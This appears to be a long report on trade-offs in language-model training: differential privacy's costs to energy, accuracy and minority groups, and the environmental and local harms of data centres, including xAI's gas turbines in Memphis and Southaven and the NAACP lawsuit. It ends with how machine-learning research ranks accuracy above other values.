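The strictest privacy setting caused 18 times the emissions of ordinary training. It needed about three times as many passes, and each pass used nearly six times as much electricity. The sixfold increase is suspicious because in another test in the same paper, where both versions made ten passes, the private one used only 6% more electricity. Its accuracy in that test was 48.5%, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary version. If each pass at the strictest setting had also used only 6% more, the total would have been about 3.4 times the electricity of ordinary training.

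The BERT experiment also used batches of 32 articles, which are tiny for private training. McKenna and colleagues found that well-chosen settings could cut computation by a factor of 5 to 100 at similar privacy and quality, so Naidu and colleagues' figures probably overstate the energy a careful developer would need. Still, private training can fail outright. In Naidu and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, the models with an epsilon of 2 or less hadn't reached 70% accuracy after 200 passes through the data, even though they had used about 100 times as much electricity as the ordinary model needed to reach it.

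*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, December 2025) seems to contradict these results. The researchers further trained six programming models on about 2 million tokens of Python code. Private training used somewhat more energy, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Scores on programming tests hardly changed, and even an epsilon of 10 cut the memorisation of software licences by about 70%. However, six models may be too few to detect a moderate increase in energy.

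The two studies are more consistent than they seem. Catal and colleagues gave every model six passes, and Naidu and colleagues also found little extra energy use when they fixed the number of passes. The large increase appeared when the private model had to match the non-private model's accuracy. Catal and colleagues started with models that could already program, so their tests mostly measured skills from earlier, non-private training. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which limited the effect of the noise.

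A hospital could therefore start with a model trained on public text and use private training only for its patients' records. That would use little extra energy, though it wouldn't protect anyone in the original training data. The model might also learn little from the records. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an existing model on articles about recent AI products and checked its claims about them. Ordinary training raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private training at an epsilon of 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before training.

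### Training privately from the start

Protecting all of the training data takes much more computation. With 10²² FLOP, the best model size is around 10 billion parameters without privacy, but McKenna and colleagues found that it was only about 100 million with differential privacy. For an epsilon between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. At those ratios, the 8-billion-parameter model would need 8 trillion to 800 trillion tokens, which is between half and 50 times as many as in the longest run. These figures are only a rough guide, because the largest model in the experiments had 778 million parameters.

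Extra energy can also stop improving a model much. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, McKenna and colleagues found almost no improvement beyond about 10²⁰ FLOP. At the rates in the running example, that much computation uses less electricity than an American household does in three days. A developer who wanted a better model would need data from more people or weaker privacy.

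VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 updates, or roughly four passes over its data. That comes to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about four times as much as the middle run in the example, though VaultGemma is an eighth of the size of that run's model. The table compares its scores (in %) with those of Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model released by OpenAI in 2019. The last row comes from Ramesh and colleagues.

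| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma with the openings of about a million passages from its training data and found no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. But its privacy guarantee, with an epsilon of 2, covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and epsilons add up, so the limit for a passage repeated seven times would be 14.

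The table also shows that private training harms factual knowledge most, because a fact that appears only a few times looks much like a personal detail. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it didn't learn even the facts it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes. But their dataset was tiny, which makes the noise especially harmful, and VaultGemma did learn some facts with a stricter privacy setting. Private models also tend to make false statements in place of the facts they haven't learned, which would be dangerous in a summary of a patient's treatment.

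### Accuracy for smaller groups

Private training can harm minorities in the same way. If only 10 of 1,000 examples in a batch come from a minority group, clipping limits their combined effect to a hundredth of the largest possible update, and the noise can easily hide it. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that a program for classifying faces by gender was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and that private training widened the gap.

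Private training doesn't always widen the accuracy gaps between demographic groups. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada and colleagues took models already trained on other images and carefully trained them further on medical scans, using differential privacy. The gaps between groups were no larger than in ordinary models. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy for each group instead of assuming that the harm is always present or that good settings have removed it.

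Compressing a model to save energy carries a similar risk. Developers can remove weak connections or store the parameters with fewer digits, often with little effect on average accuracy. Hooker and colleagues (2020) showed in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* that a compressed model's errors can fall disproportionately on types of examples that were rare in the training data. More training data can help if it includes more examples of these types.

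### Small languages and interpretability

Longer training leaves more room for languages other than English. Meta said that over 5% of Llama 3's training data was in more than 30 other languages. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, that is at least 750 billion tokens, almost five times the total in the example's shortest run. But adding only English text does not help speakers of other languages, and a filter that favours text resembling English benchmarks would leave them worse off.

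The smallest languages have so little text that a developer may have to train a model on the same few websites many times, which makes it more likely to memorise what they contain. In a language with a few thousand speakers, readers may recognise a person even without a name. Better coverage of these languages can therefore conflict with privacy, and it would make sense to ask the speakers which they prefer.

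*Interpretability* means being able to work out why a model gives a particular answer. Models that are easier to interpret often use less energy too. A doctor can inspect a short statistical formula, like the one that matched deep learning in Varoquaux and colleagues' epilepsy example. But this link comes from the type and size of the model, not the length of training. All three training runs in this report's example produce a network with 8 billion parameters, which is hard to interpret, so choosing the shortest run would save electricity without making the model easier to interpret.

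### Who can afford to train models

Expensive training limits who can take part in research. Wei and colleagues' longest training run for a model with 8 billion parameters took about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, so university researchers can still do useful experiments at this scale. A recent leading model takes about 4,000 times as much computation. The few organisations that can afford that decide which languages to include, what data to use and which results to publish. Judging research by tests that reward large datasets strengthens their position, which is one reason Dotan and Milli regard such evaluation as value-laden.

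Formal privacy could concentrate power further. Only a few companies have data from a billion people, so a rule requiring every model to use differential privacy from the start might protect the public and also protect those companies from competition. Smaller developers would need a public dataset, a shared project or an existing model to build on.

However, using a good model is getting about 13 times cheaper each year, Epoch AI estimates. A small clinic doesn't need to train a leading model to benefit from one. Developers such as Meta and the Allen Institute for AI also publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt them without repeating the original training, which saves energy as well as money.

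Open weights also help outsiders check what companies have done. Cooper and colleagues could measure how much of each book the models had memorised because the weights were public. But anyone looking for personal data can use the same access, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Users also can't change what went into a finished model's training, so open weights spread the benefits of large models more widely than they spread control over how the models are made.

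### Which values move together

The table assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Choice | Values it tends to help | Values it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate text | Privacy, energy saving, often accuracy | Few, if the filter is careful |
| Collect less personal data | Privacy, energy saving if training gets shorter | Accuracy, especially for groups with little data |
| Train longer on new text | Accuracy, coverage of small languages, dilution of personal details | Energy saving, data minimisation |
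| Repeat the same text many times | Accuracy, for the first few passes | Energy saving, privacy |
| Train a larger model | Accuracy | Energy saving, privacy, interpretability, access to research |
| Use differential privacy from the start | Privacy of all the training data | Accuracy, energy saving, data minimisation, smaller groups |
| Use it only for later training | Privacy of the added data, with little extra energy | Learning of new facts |
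| Compress the finished model | Energy saving, access | Accuracy for smaller groups |
| Publish the weights | Access, outside scrutiny, energy saving through reuse | Privacy, if the model has memorised personal data |

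## Finding out who bears the environmental costs

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens instead of 1.6 trillion takes another 585 MWh. Unless clean sources can supply all of it, some power plants burn more gas or coal, and people who may never use the model breathe the exhaust, live with the warming or pay more for their own electricity. A developer can trace these effects by starting with the data centre's location, which determines which power plants increase their output when it draws more power. The weather then determines where their pollution goes. The chips, the cooling water and the grid connection affect other people.

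| Cost | Who bears it | Where and when | How well researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Everyone, but especially people in hot, poor or low-lying places | Worldwide, for centuries | Emissions well, the resulting harm only roughly |
| Air pollution | People near power plants or downwind of them | Up to several states away, while the plants run and for years afterwards | National totals by modelling, single neighbourhoods poorly |
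| Water use | Households and farms that share the supply | Near the data centre and its power plants, mostly in droughts | Well where operators publish their use, but many don't |
| Electricity bills | Other customers on the same grid | Across a region, sometimes before the data centre opens | Wholesale prices well, the effect on household bills less so |
| Mining and waste | Miners, recyclers and their neighbours | Often in poorer countries, years before or after the training | Poorly |

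### Climate change

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever a power plant releases it, so living near a data centre doesn't increase a person's exposure to this harm. Daniel Bressler estimated in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021) that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra temperature-related death somewhere in the world by 2100. At that rate, the longest run's 260 tonnes would cause 0.06 deaths, or one death for every 17 such runs. Bressler assumed about 4°C of warming by 2100, more than most forecasters now expect, and his estimate was about half as high in a scenario with strong climate policy. But he also left out deaths from floods and crop failures, and all deaths after 2100.

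To estimate a site's emissions, a developer needs to know which power plants supply it. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) describes how Francesca Dominici's group at Harvard worked this out for the largest American data centres. Nobody had published a reliable list of these sites, so the group compiled one of 403 and checked each against satellite images. The researchers couldn't observe how heavily the data centres were used, so they modelled a range of possibilities for the year to April 2025. They then assigned emissions to each site according to the mix of power plants on its regional grid.

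The 403 sites used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours of electricity and caused about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, roughly as much as Denmark emits. Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the electricity. These totals work out to about 310 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the longest run would emit about 200 tonnes at an average site, compared with 260 in the example. A unit of electricity in Wyoming caused more than twice the emissions of one in Oregon. The totals include ordinary cloud computing as well as AI but leave out smaller data centres.

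### Air pollution far from the data centre

Burning gas or coal also produces nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone (the main ingredient of smog) and fine particles. Coal plants add sulphur dioxide, which forms more particles. Fine particles can cause heart attacks, strokes and lung disease.

Yuang Chen, Noelle Selin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated how many Americans die early because of pollution from generating data centres' electricity. They used a model of the American grid, with more than 10,000 generators, to identify hour by hour which ones produced more power because of data centres. They used a second model to simulate how the pollution spread and reacted in the air, and earlier health research to convert the pollution into deaths. Their estimate was about 650 premature deaths in 2023, 513 from fine particles and 137 from ozone, according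 to MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality*.

Most of the data centres' electricity demand was in Virginia and Texas, but death rates there were only about half those in most Midwestern states. When data centres in Virginia draw more power, much of it comes from older coal and gas plants in the Ohio Valley. Edwards (2026), in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths*, reports high death rates in Nebraska and Iowa, and elevated rates in Kansas and Missouri, which have few data centres. Data centres used 3.8% of the country's electricity but accounted for 5.3% of the deaths from generating it, or about 40% more deaths per kilowatt-hour than average.

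American power plants generated about 4,200 terawatt-hours in 2023, which implies one premature death from air pollution for roughly every 245,000 MWh that data centres used. The extra 585 MWh in the longest run would cause about 0.0024 deaths, or one for every 420 developers who made the same choice. A run that used about 320,000 MWh, the estimate for Grok 4, would cause 1.3 deaths. Even the lower of Bressler's estimates implies about ten times as many deaths from warming as from air pollution, but deaths from air pollution happen sooner and mostly in the same country as the power plants.

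Dominici's group at Harvard divided up emissions using the average power mix on each grid, which is a sensible way to share responsibility for past emissions. The MIT group estimated which plants would have generated less power if the data centres hadn't existed. That is closer to what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to use another 585 MWh, although the plants that generate more power for one more training run may not be the ones that do so for the whole industry.

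### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A national model can't show what happens when a company sets up its own power plant beside a neighbourhood. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre called Colossus in a former factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. The grid couldn't quickly supply all the electricity xAI wanted, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, had counted 35 in aerial photographs. None had an air permit, and the county health department said portable turbines didn't need one for their first 364 days.

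People freed from slavery founded the nearby neighbourhood of Boxtown, which is still mostly Black. Its residents already lived near an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas-fired power station. A 2013 study had estimated that the cancer risk from air pollution in south-west Memphis was about four times the national average.

It is hard to tell how much the turbines worsened the air. In August 2025, *TIME* magazine reported that University of Tennessee researchers had analysed satellite data and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs and can trigger asthma attacks, had risen by 79% around the data centre since it opened. The city of Memphis had commissioned tests for ten pollutants at three sites that June and announced that none had reached dangerous levels.

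Neither finding shows what residents breathed over the year. Satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air below them, usually about once a day, and peaks can rise far more than the average does. The city's tests covered only two days and left out ozone. Street-level monitors running before and after the turbines arrived would have given a much better answer.

xAI said that it was complying with all applicable laws. In July 2025 the county gave it a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, and limited them to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

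xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, gets power from turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had 18 turbines there in summer 2025 and later 57. By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney). That capacity is enough to power more than 1.4 million homes.

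The nearest homes are half a mile away, and a primary school is within about a mile. Gaffney describes a constant drone that carries into houses despite a $7 million sound wall. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, says it keeps her children awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think the family could afford to move. Residents have filed a separate lawsuit over the noise.

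Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers suing xAI, says 27 of the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. These are potential emissions, which normally assume that turbines run at full power all year, so actual emissions may be lower. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged figure of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides for the larger plant.

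The 27 turbines have a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Per megawatt, they could therefore emit about ten times the nitrogen oxides that the Memphis permit allows. This suggests that xAI could avoid most of this pollution, though not the carbon dioxide, and still have the electricity.

### The lawsuit over the turbines

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its gas turbines in Southaven did not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they can run. In April the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. In May it asked the court for an emergency order to stop the turbines, as Mississippi Free Press' *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven, NAACP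 Argues* reports.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, the company argued that the NAACP couldn't sue on its members' behalf, that states have the main responsibility for air quality, and that only the government may enforce federal law. The US Justice Department took xAI's side in June. In a filing quoted in Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit* (2026), it accused the NAACP of trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations. A Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary leading models able to support national-security work.

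On 19 October the court refused the department's bid to end the case. Five days later, Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reported that the department had filed a claim seeking a declaration that it could end the lawsuit. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines weren't exempt as "mobile sources" and that citizen groups could constitutionally bring such cases, as Stan (2026) explains in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The regulator's earlier advice to xAI didn't bind the court. The rulings let the case continue but don't settle what xAI must pay or install.

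Penalties alone may not deter a company in this position. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day for a year, the total would be about $1.2 billion. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $5 billion to $6 billion for 495 megawatts. This is revenue, not profit, but a company could still decide that running the turbines early was worth the fine.

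### Water, land, mining and waste

A site with low carbon emissions can still harm people in other ways. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) at the United Nations University estimated the carbon dioxide emitted, and the water and land used, to supply data centres' electricity. All three depend on the energy source and location. Replacing coal with bioenergy, for example, cuts carbon emissions by 70% on average but multiplies water use by more than 30 and land use by 100. Bioenergy is an extreme case, since wind turbines and solar panels need hardly any water.

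The table scales the university's projections for 2030, as given in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), down to the 650 MWh used by the longest run.

| Footprint | All data centres in 2030 (945 TWh) | Longest run, at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 399 million tonnes | 270 tonnes |
| Water | 9.3 trillion litres | 6.4 million litres |
| Land | 14,500 square kilometres | 1 hectare |

The carbon figure is close to the example's 260 tonnes. The water figure is over seven times the 840,000 litres calculated from Morrison and colleagues' rate for the power plants supplying Olmo 3. This is presumably because Aczel and colleagues count more of the supply chain and more water-intensive energy sources.

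According to the university's press release, 9.3 trillion litres would meet the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people, which assumes only about 20 litres a day each. The same amount is only about 0.2% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide, most of which goes to farming. Neither comparison helps much in judging a particular data centre, because a litre matters far more where water is scarce.

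Aczel and colleagues give several local examples. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres are drawing on water supplies during long droughts. In Uruguay, a company planned a water-intensive data centre during a 2023 drought that left the capital's tap water unsafe to drink. The project didn't cause that shortage, but residents had good reason to ask how it would affect the next one. In Ireland, data centres put pressure on the grid. They used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households combined, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028.

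A site that is good for limiting carbon emissions and water use may be worse for air pollution. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute describes research that recommends states such as Nebraska and South Dakota for AI servers because they have plentiful renewable energy and less water stress. Both states also have high death rates from data centres' air pollution in the MIT study. New servers there could add to these deaths if coal plants supply them when the wind drops, so the developer would need to check which plants would provide the extra power.

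Mining and waste are harder to trace. Smelters mix ore from many mines, so even a chip maker may not know which communities its metals came from. The United Nations University projects that AI equipment could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, or about 3% of the expected world total. Much of it would go to low-income countries with weak protection for workers. Meanwhile, over 90% of specialised AI computing is in the United States and China, and more than 150 countries have little or none.

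### Electricity bills

PJM, the largest American grid operator, runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 states and Washington, D.C. E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) reports that the total cost of wholesale power there rose from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later. The figures come from Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor.

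Data centres raise this cost partly through the *capacity market*, in which PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets the payments by auction, based on forecasts of demand. A forecast of many new data centres therefore raises the price for every customer, even if the data centres open late or not at all.

In its review of the first half of 2026, the monitor attributed $10.48 per megawatt-hour in capacity payments, or 9% of the wholesale price, to existing and expected data centres (Utility Dive, 2026). The wholesale price rose by $38.34 from a year earlier, from $76.16 to $114.50, according to *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (MyChesCo, 2026). Capacity payments for data centres can therefore explain at most 27% of the rise, and less if customers were already paying some of them a year earlier. The $10.48 excludes any effect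 data centres had on the price of electricity itself or on transmission. If suppliers passed the $10.48 on in full, a household that uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day would pay about $110 more a year.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the opposite pattern in earlier years when they compared prices across states (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, 2025). From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose where demand shrank, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association.

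A new customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. For example, if a utility has to recover $100 million a year for its power lines and sells 1 million megawatt-hours (MWh), it has to charge $100 per MWh for the lines. If a data centre buys another 250,000 MWh and the existing lines can carry it, the charge falls to $80 for everyone. But if the utility has to spend more than $25 million a year on new equipment to serve the data centre, the charge rises above $100.

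The two findings are consistent because many states had spare capacity before 2024, while PJM is now short of it. The Berkeley researchers had warned that the effect "could go either way" (Wiser, 2025, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*), and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) pointed to PJM as a sign that the earlier pattern might not last. The result also depends on how regulators divide the bill. If they make data centres pay for the equipment built to serve them, households can still benefit from sharing the older costs with them.

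### Who benefits and who should pay

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or flood victims in Sudan to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English-language models. Nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or Sudanese Arabic.

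The language gap has narrowed since then because leading chatbots now handle many languages, though they generally work better in English. But over two billion people still don't use the internet, and many of them live in places where heat and floods will do the most harm. A developer could test the concern by listing the languages and countries in which people will use the model.

*The polluter should pay.* Charging whoever causes the pollution also gives them a reason to reduce it. This principle is easy to apply in Southaven, where xAI chose and operates the turbines. It is harder to apply in the running example, where a utility burns the gas, a second company owns the data centre, and the developer only rents the chips. One solution is to charge the utility for the harm and let it pass the cost on to the data centre, the developer and finally the users. That works only if the charge roughly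 matches the harm, and it doesn't help people with asthma unless some of the money reaches them.

*Those who benefit should pay.* This principle can cover harm that nobody has charged the polluter for. Under it, a company that profits from the model would contribute more than a student who sometimes uses the free version. But people can benefit from a model without having had any say in how it was trained, and it seems unfair to charge them heavily for the developer's decision. On either principle, it is hard to defend charging a household in PJM's region $110 a year for capacity that data centres need, unless the household gets something comparable in return.

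*Affected people should have a say.* Money can't fully replace consent, because a family may not want to sell its clean air at any price the company would offer. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, Abre' Conner of the NAACP argues that communities should decide what happens to their air. When a company applies for a major air permit, residents can normally see the expected emissions and object before the plant starts up. Southaven residents had no such chance before the first turbines arrived.

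It is less clear who should count as affected. Someone in Iowa who breathes pollution caused by a data centre in Virginia has no vote on the planning board in Virginia. Giving a veto to everyone with any exposure would stop almost all construction, including wind farms and power lines. A reasonable rule would give the most influence to the people with the most at stake and leave pollution that crosses state lines to the federal government.

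Future generations can't object to a permit. Between 15 and 40% of the carbon dioxide that people emit this century will still be in the air after a thousand years, but developers often replace a model within a year or two. People in 2100 may be better off because of medicines that researchers discover with AI, which is a good reason to support some training runs. That possible benefit does little to justify a run whose only result is a slightly better shopping assistant.

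### Replies to these concerns

AI causes less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so someone who wants to slow climate change should probably worry more about coal plants and cars. However, this doesn't excuse avoidable emissions, because almost any activity looks small if the economy is divided into small enough parts. The global share also doesn't measure local harm, such as air pollution for residents of Boxtown.

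Defenders of large models also point out that many people benefit from them. Kaveh Madani, who led the United Nations University's investigation, agrees that AI is improving the lives of billions of people. If a model helps a hundred million students and harms a few thousand neighbours, the total benefit may well outweigh the harm. But the students could have the same model if its developer paid for pollution controls. Likewise, if the whole country needs Grok for national security, it can pay to clean up Grok's power supply instead of leaving the families who live nearest to bear the pollution.

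Host towns can gain tax revenue and jobs. Memphis decided in 2025 to spend a quarter of its property tax from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles of the data centre, which directly compensates the people most affected. Tax revenue can pay for a clinic, but it doesn't prevent the asthma treated there. Compensation is harder to arrange for Colossus 2, because the data centre is in Tennessee while the turbines and their exhaust are in Mississippi.

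A company can also buy clean power. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) reports that António Guterres has called on AI companies to run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. This would remove most of the climate and air-pollution harm if the renewable power were generated on the same grid and in the same hour as the companies used it. But a contract with a solar farm in another state would not help Taylor Logsdon's family while the turbines kept running.

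### One training run's share of the harm

Suppose the developer rents a thousand chips for three weeks in a data centre powered by turbines like the 27 in Southaven. The simplest way to work out the run's share of the pollution is by its electricity use. At the potential emission rate, generating the extra 585 MWh for the longest run would release about 210 kilograms of nitrogen oxides. The full plant, at 1,775 megawatts, could generate that much electricity in 20 minutes, and nobody could link one child's asthma attack to the emissions from so short a period.

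Cancelling a single run at short notice may make no difference, as the developer might add, because another customer would rent the chips and the turbines would keep running. Over a longer period, though, data-centre operators add capacity when demand grows. If they add a 25-megawatt turbine for every 25 megawatts of new demand, a customer who needs 1.2 megawatts has about a one in twenty chance of triggering a new turbine. Although only a few customers trigger one, each is on average responsible for about its share of the electricity.

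Developers have more control over where they train a model than over where people use it. Operators often run models near large cities to shorten users' wait for answers, and some customers require their data to stay in their own country. No users are waiting during training, so a developer who needs a thousand chips can choose among many sites, though the very largest runs need so many chips in one place that only a few sites will do. Choosing a grid as clean as France's would avoid most of the run's emissions. A developer can ask which power plants supply a site, and who lives near them, before signing the rental contract.

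## Identifying the order of values behind the choice

A developer who rents chips is also choosing the power plants that supply them, even without asking where the electricity comes from. The training plan probably won't mention those plants. It will give a number of tokens, and readers will have to infer the developer's priorities from that number.

Suppose the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model picks the middle run. Going from 0.16 trillion to 1.6 trillion tokens took about 4 MWh for each 0.01 reduction in loss, and going on to 16 trillion would have taken about 78 MWh for each 0.01. The developer has therefore acted as if a 0.01 reduction were worth between 4 and 78 MWh. Someone who trains on 16 trillion tokens and then stops has acted as if it were worth at least 78 MWh, but less than the 380 MWh that the next 0.01 would take.

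Neither of them pursues accuracy no matter how much energy it takes, since both eventually stop. Their choices show only how much electricity each would use for a given gain in accuracy, and even that assumes they knew about the electricity use and were free to choose differently.

### Dotan and Milli's argument

Dotan and Milli look for a value hierarchy in a whole field of research. They ask how deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, displaced other types of model, and whether its rise was simply a matter of better models winning. Their argument has four steps:

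1. Which type of model counts as better depends on the test.
2. Tests with plenty of data and computing power favour deep learning.
3. Providing that data and computing power has costs for privacy and the environment, and concentrates power in a few organisations.
4. Anyone who treats the winner of such tests as simply better therefore ranks accuracy above those other values, knowingly or not.

Which model wins can depend on the test, unless one model is better under all conditions. One model may do better with a thousand examples and another with a million, so whoever sets the number of examples also determines which model wins. Likewise, the longest of the three training runs wins if the test is the lowest loss, but the middle run wins if the test is the lowest loss for under 100 MWh.

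There is also good evidence that large tests favour deep learning. Large networks can do badly when data is scarce, as Bryant and Liu found with handwritten digits. The 2010 ImageNet contest had about 1.46 million pictures in 1,000 classes, while PASCAL VOC, the established contest it ran alongside, had 19,737 in 20 classes. Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer-vision contests with neural networks in the 16 months before AlexNet's victory, but that these wins had far less effect on the field. They think ImageNet's size was an important reason for the difference.

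But researchers also had a largely non-political reason to take ImageNet seriously. Sorting pictures into 1,000 classes is harder than sorting them into 20, and luck can't easily explain a lead of ten percentage points. AlexNet's win was therefore unusually good evidence that neural networks would succeed at other tasks, as they later did. The organisers also hadn't designed the contest around neural networks, since nobody entered a deep one in the first two years.

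The drawbacks in the third step are real, but their size depends on circumstances. Dotan and Milli compare expensive computing to golden rice, a genetically modified crop that provides vitamin A. Even if the rice is cheap, farmers who switch to it come to depend on its suppliers, which they wouldn't if they grew local crops rich in the vitamin. Models with downloadable weights reduce this kind of dependence but don't remove it, because somebody still has to train them.

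Their example of environmental harm comes from Strubell and colleagues' 2019 paper, and is presumably the estimate that turned out to be 88 times too high. The correction no longer helps the other side much, because an outside estimate of GPT-4's emissions is about 50 times the mistaken figure. For privacy, the kind of data matters more than the amount. A few thousand patient records can reveal a great deal about people, unlike a million photographs of galaxies.

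The conclusion applies only to people who base their decision on accuracy alone. A researcher can report that one model is more accurate without recommending that anyone build it. But a funder, reviewer or company that decides what to support solely by that score ranks accuracy above other values.

Dotan and Milli also describe cases in which people openly put another value above accuracy. American law bars lenders from offering single people worse terms than married people, even if data show that single people repay less often. Lawmakers decided that equal treatment mattered more than better prediction.

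### What influential papers praise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines how often researchers consider qualities other than performance. It covers the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every quality presented as desirable.

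| Value | Share of papers that praised it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Only 15% of the papers gave some justification for linking their work to a social need, while 68% mentioned no social need. One paper discussed possible harms, and another mentioned them without discussion.

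The high score for efficiency is weak evidence that researchers care about saving energy, because only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency valued using few resources. More often, the papers valued efficiency as a way to improve performance, by letting a method handle a larger model or dataset with the same resources. None offered evidence that their method would reduce emissions.

Identifying values in a text takes judgement. When two members of the team annotated the same paper, they agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. Their disagreements can't explain a gap between 96% and 1%. The results also fit the smaller survey in Green AI, in which most papers aimed for accuracy.

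The gap is better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what its members believed. Conference papers are short and written to satisfy reviewers, so a researcher who worries about emissions may still not mention them. The newest papers in the study are also from 2019, and NeurIPS began asking authors about the broader impact of their work in 2020.

### Why concern rarely changes practice

For *As an individual, I suppose you can't really do much* (2025), Sinem Görücü and colleagues at King's College London interviewed 23 people who work on machine learning in universities and companies, mostly in Britain, Turkey and China. The participants had volunteered and were unusually concerned about the climate, but even they treated sustainability as "nice to have" and ranked it below speed, competition and deadlines.

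In King's College London's *AI engineers don't feel empowered to tackle sustainability crisis, new research suggests* (2025), one PhD student imagined telling a supervisor that they wouldn't use the university's high-performance computer because "I feel bad for the penguins in the Antarctic", and didn't expect this to be well received. Another participant says that sustainability is "not a metric of performance".

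Martin Cooper, writing for BCS, a British professional body for computing, reports that many participants considered their own models too small to matter and blamed large technology companies. That view is reasonable for someone who trains small models on a laptop. One manager responsible for ethical AI thought sustainability should count but didn't know how to measure it.

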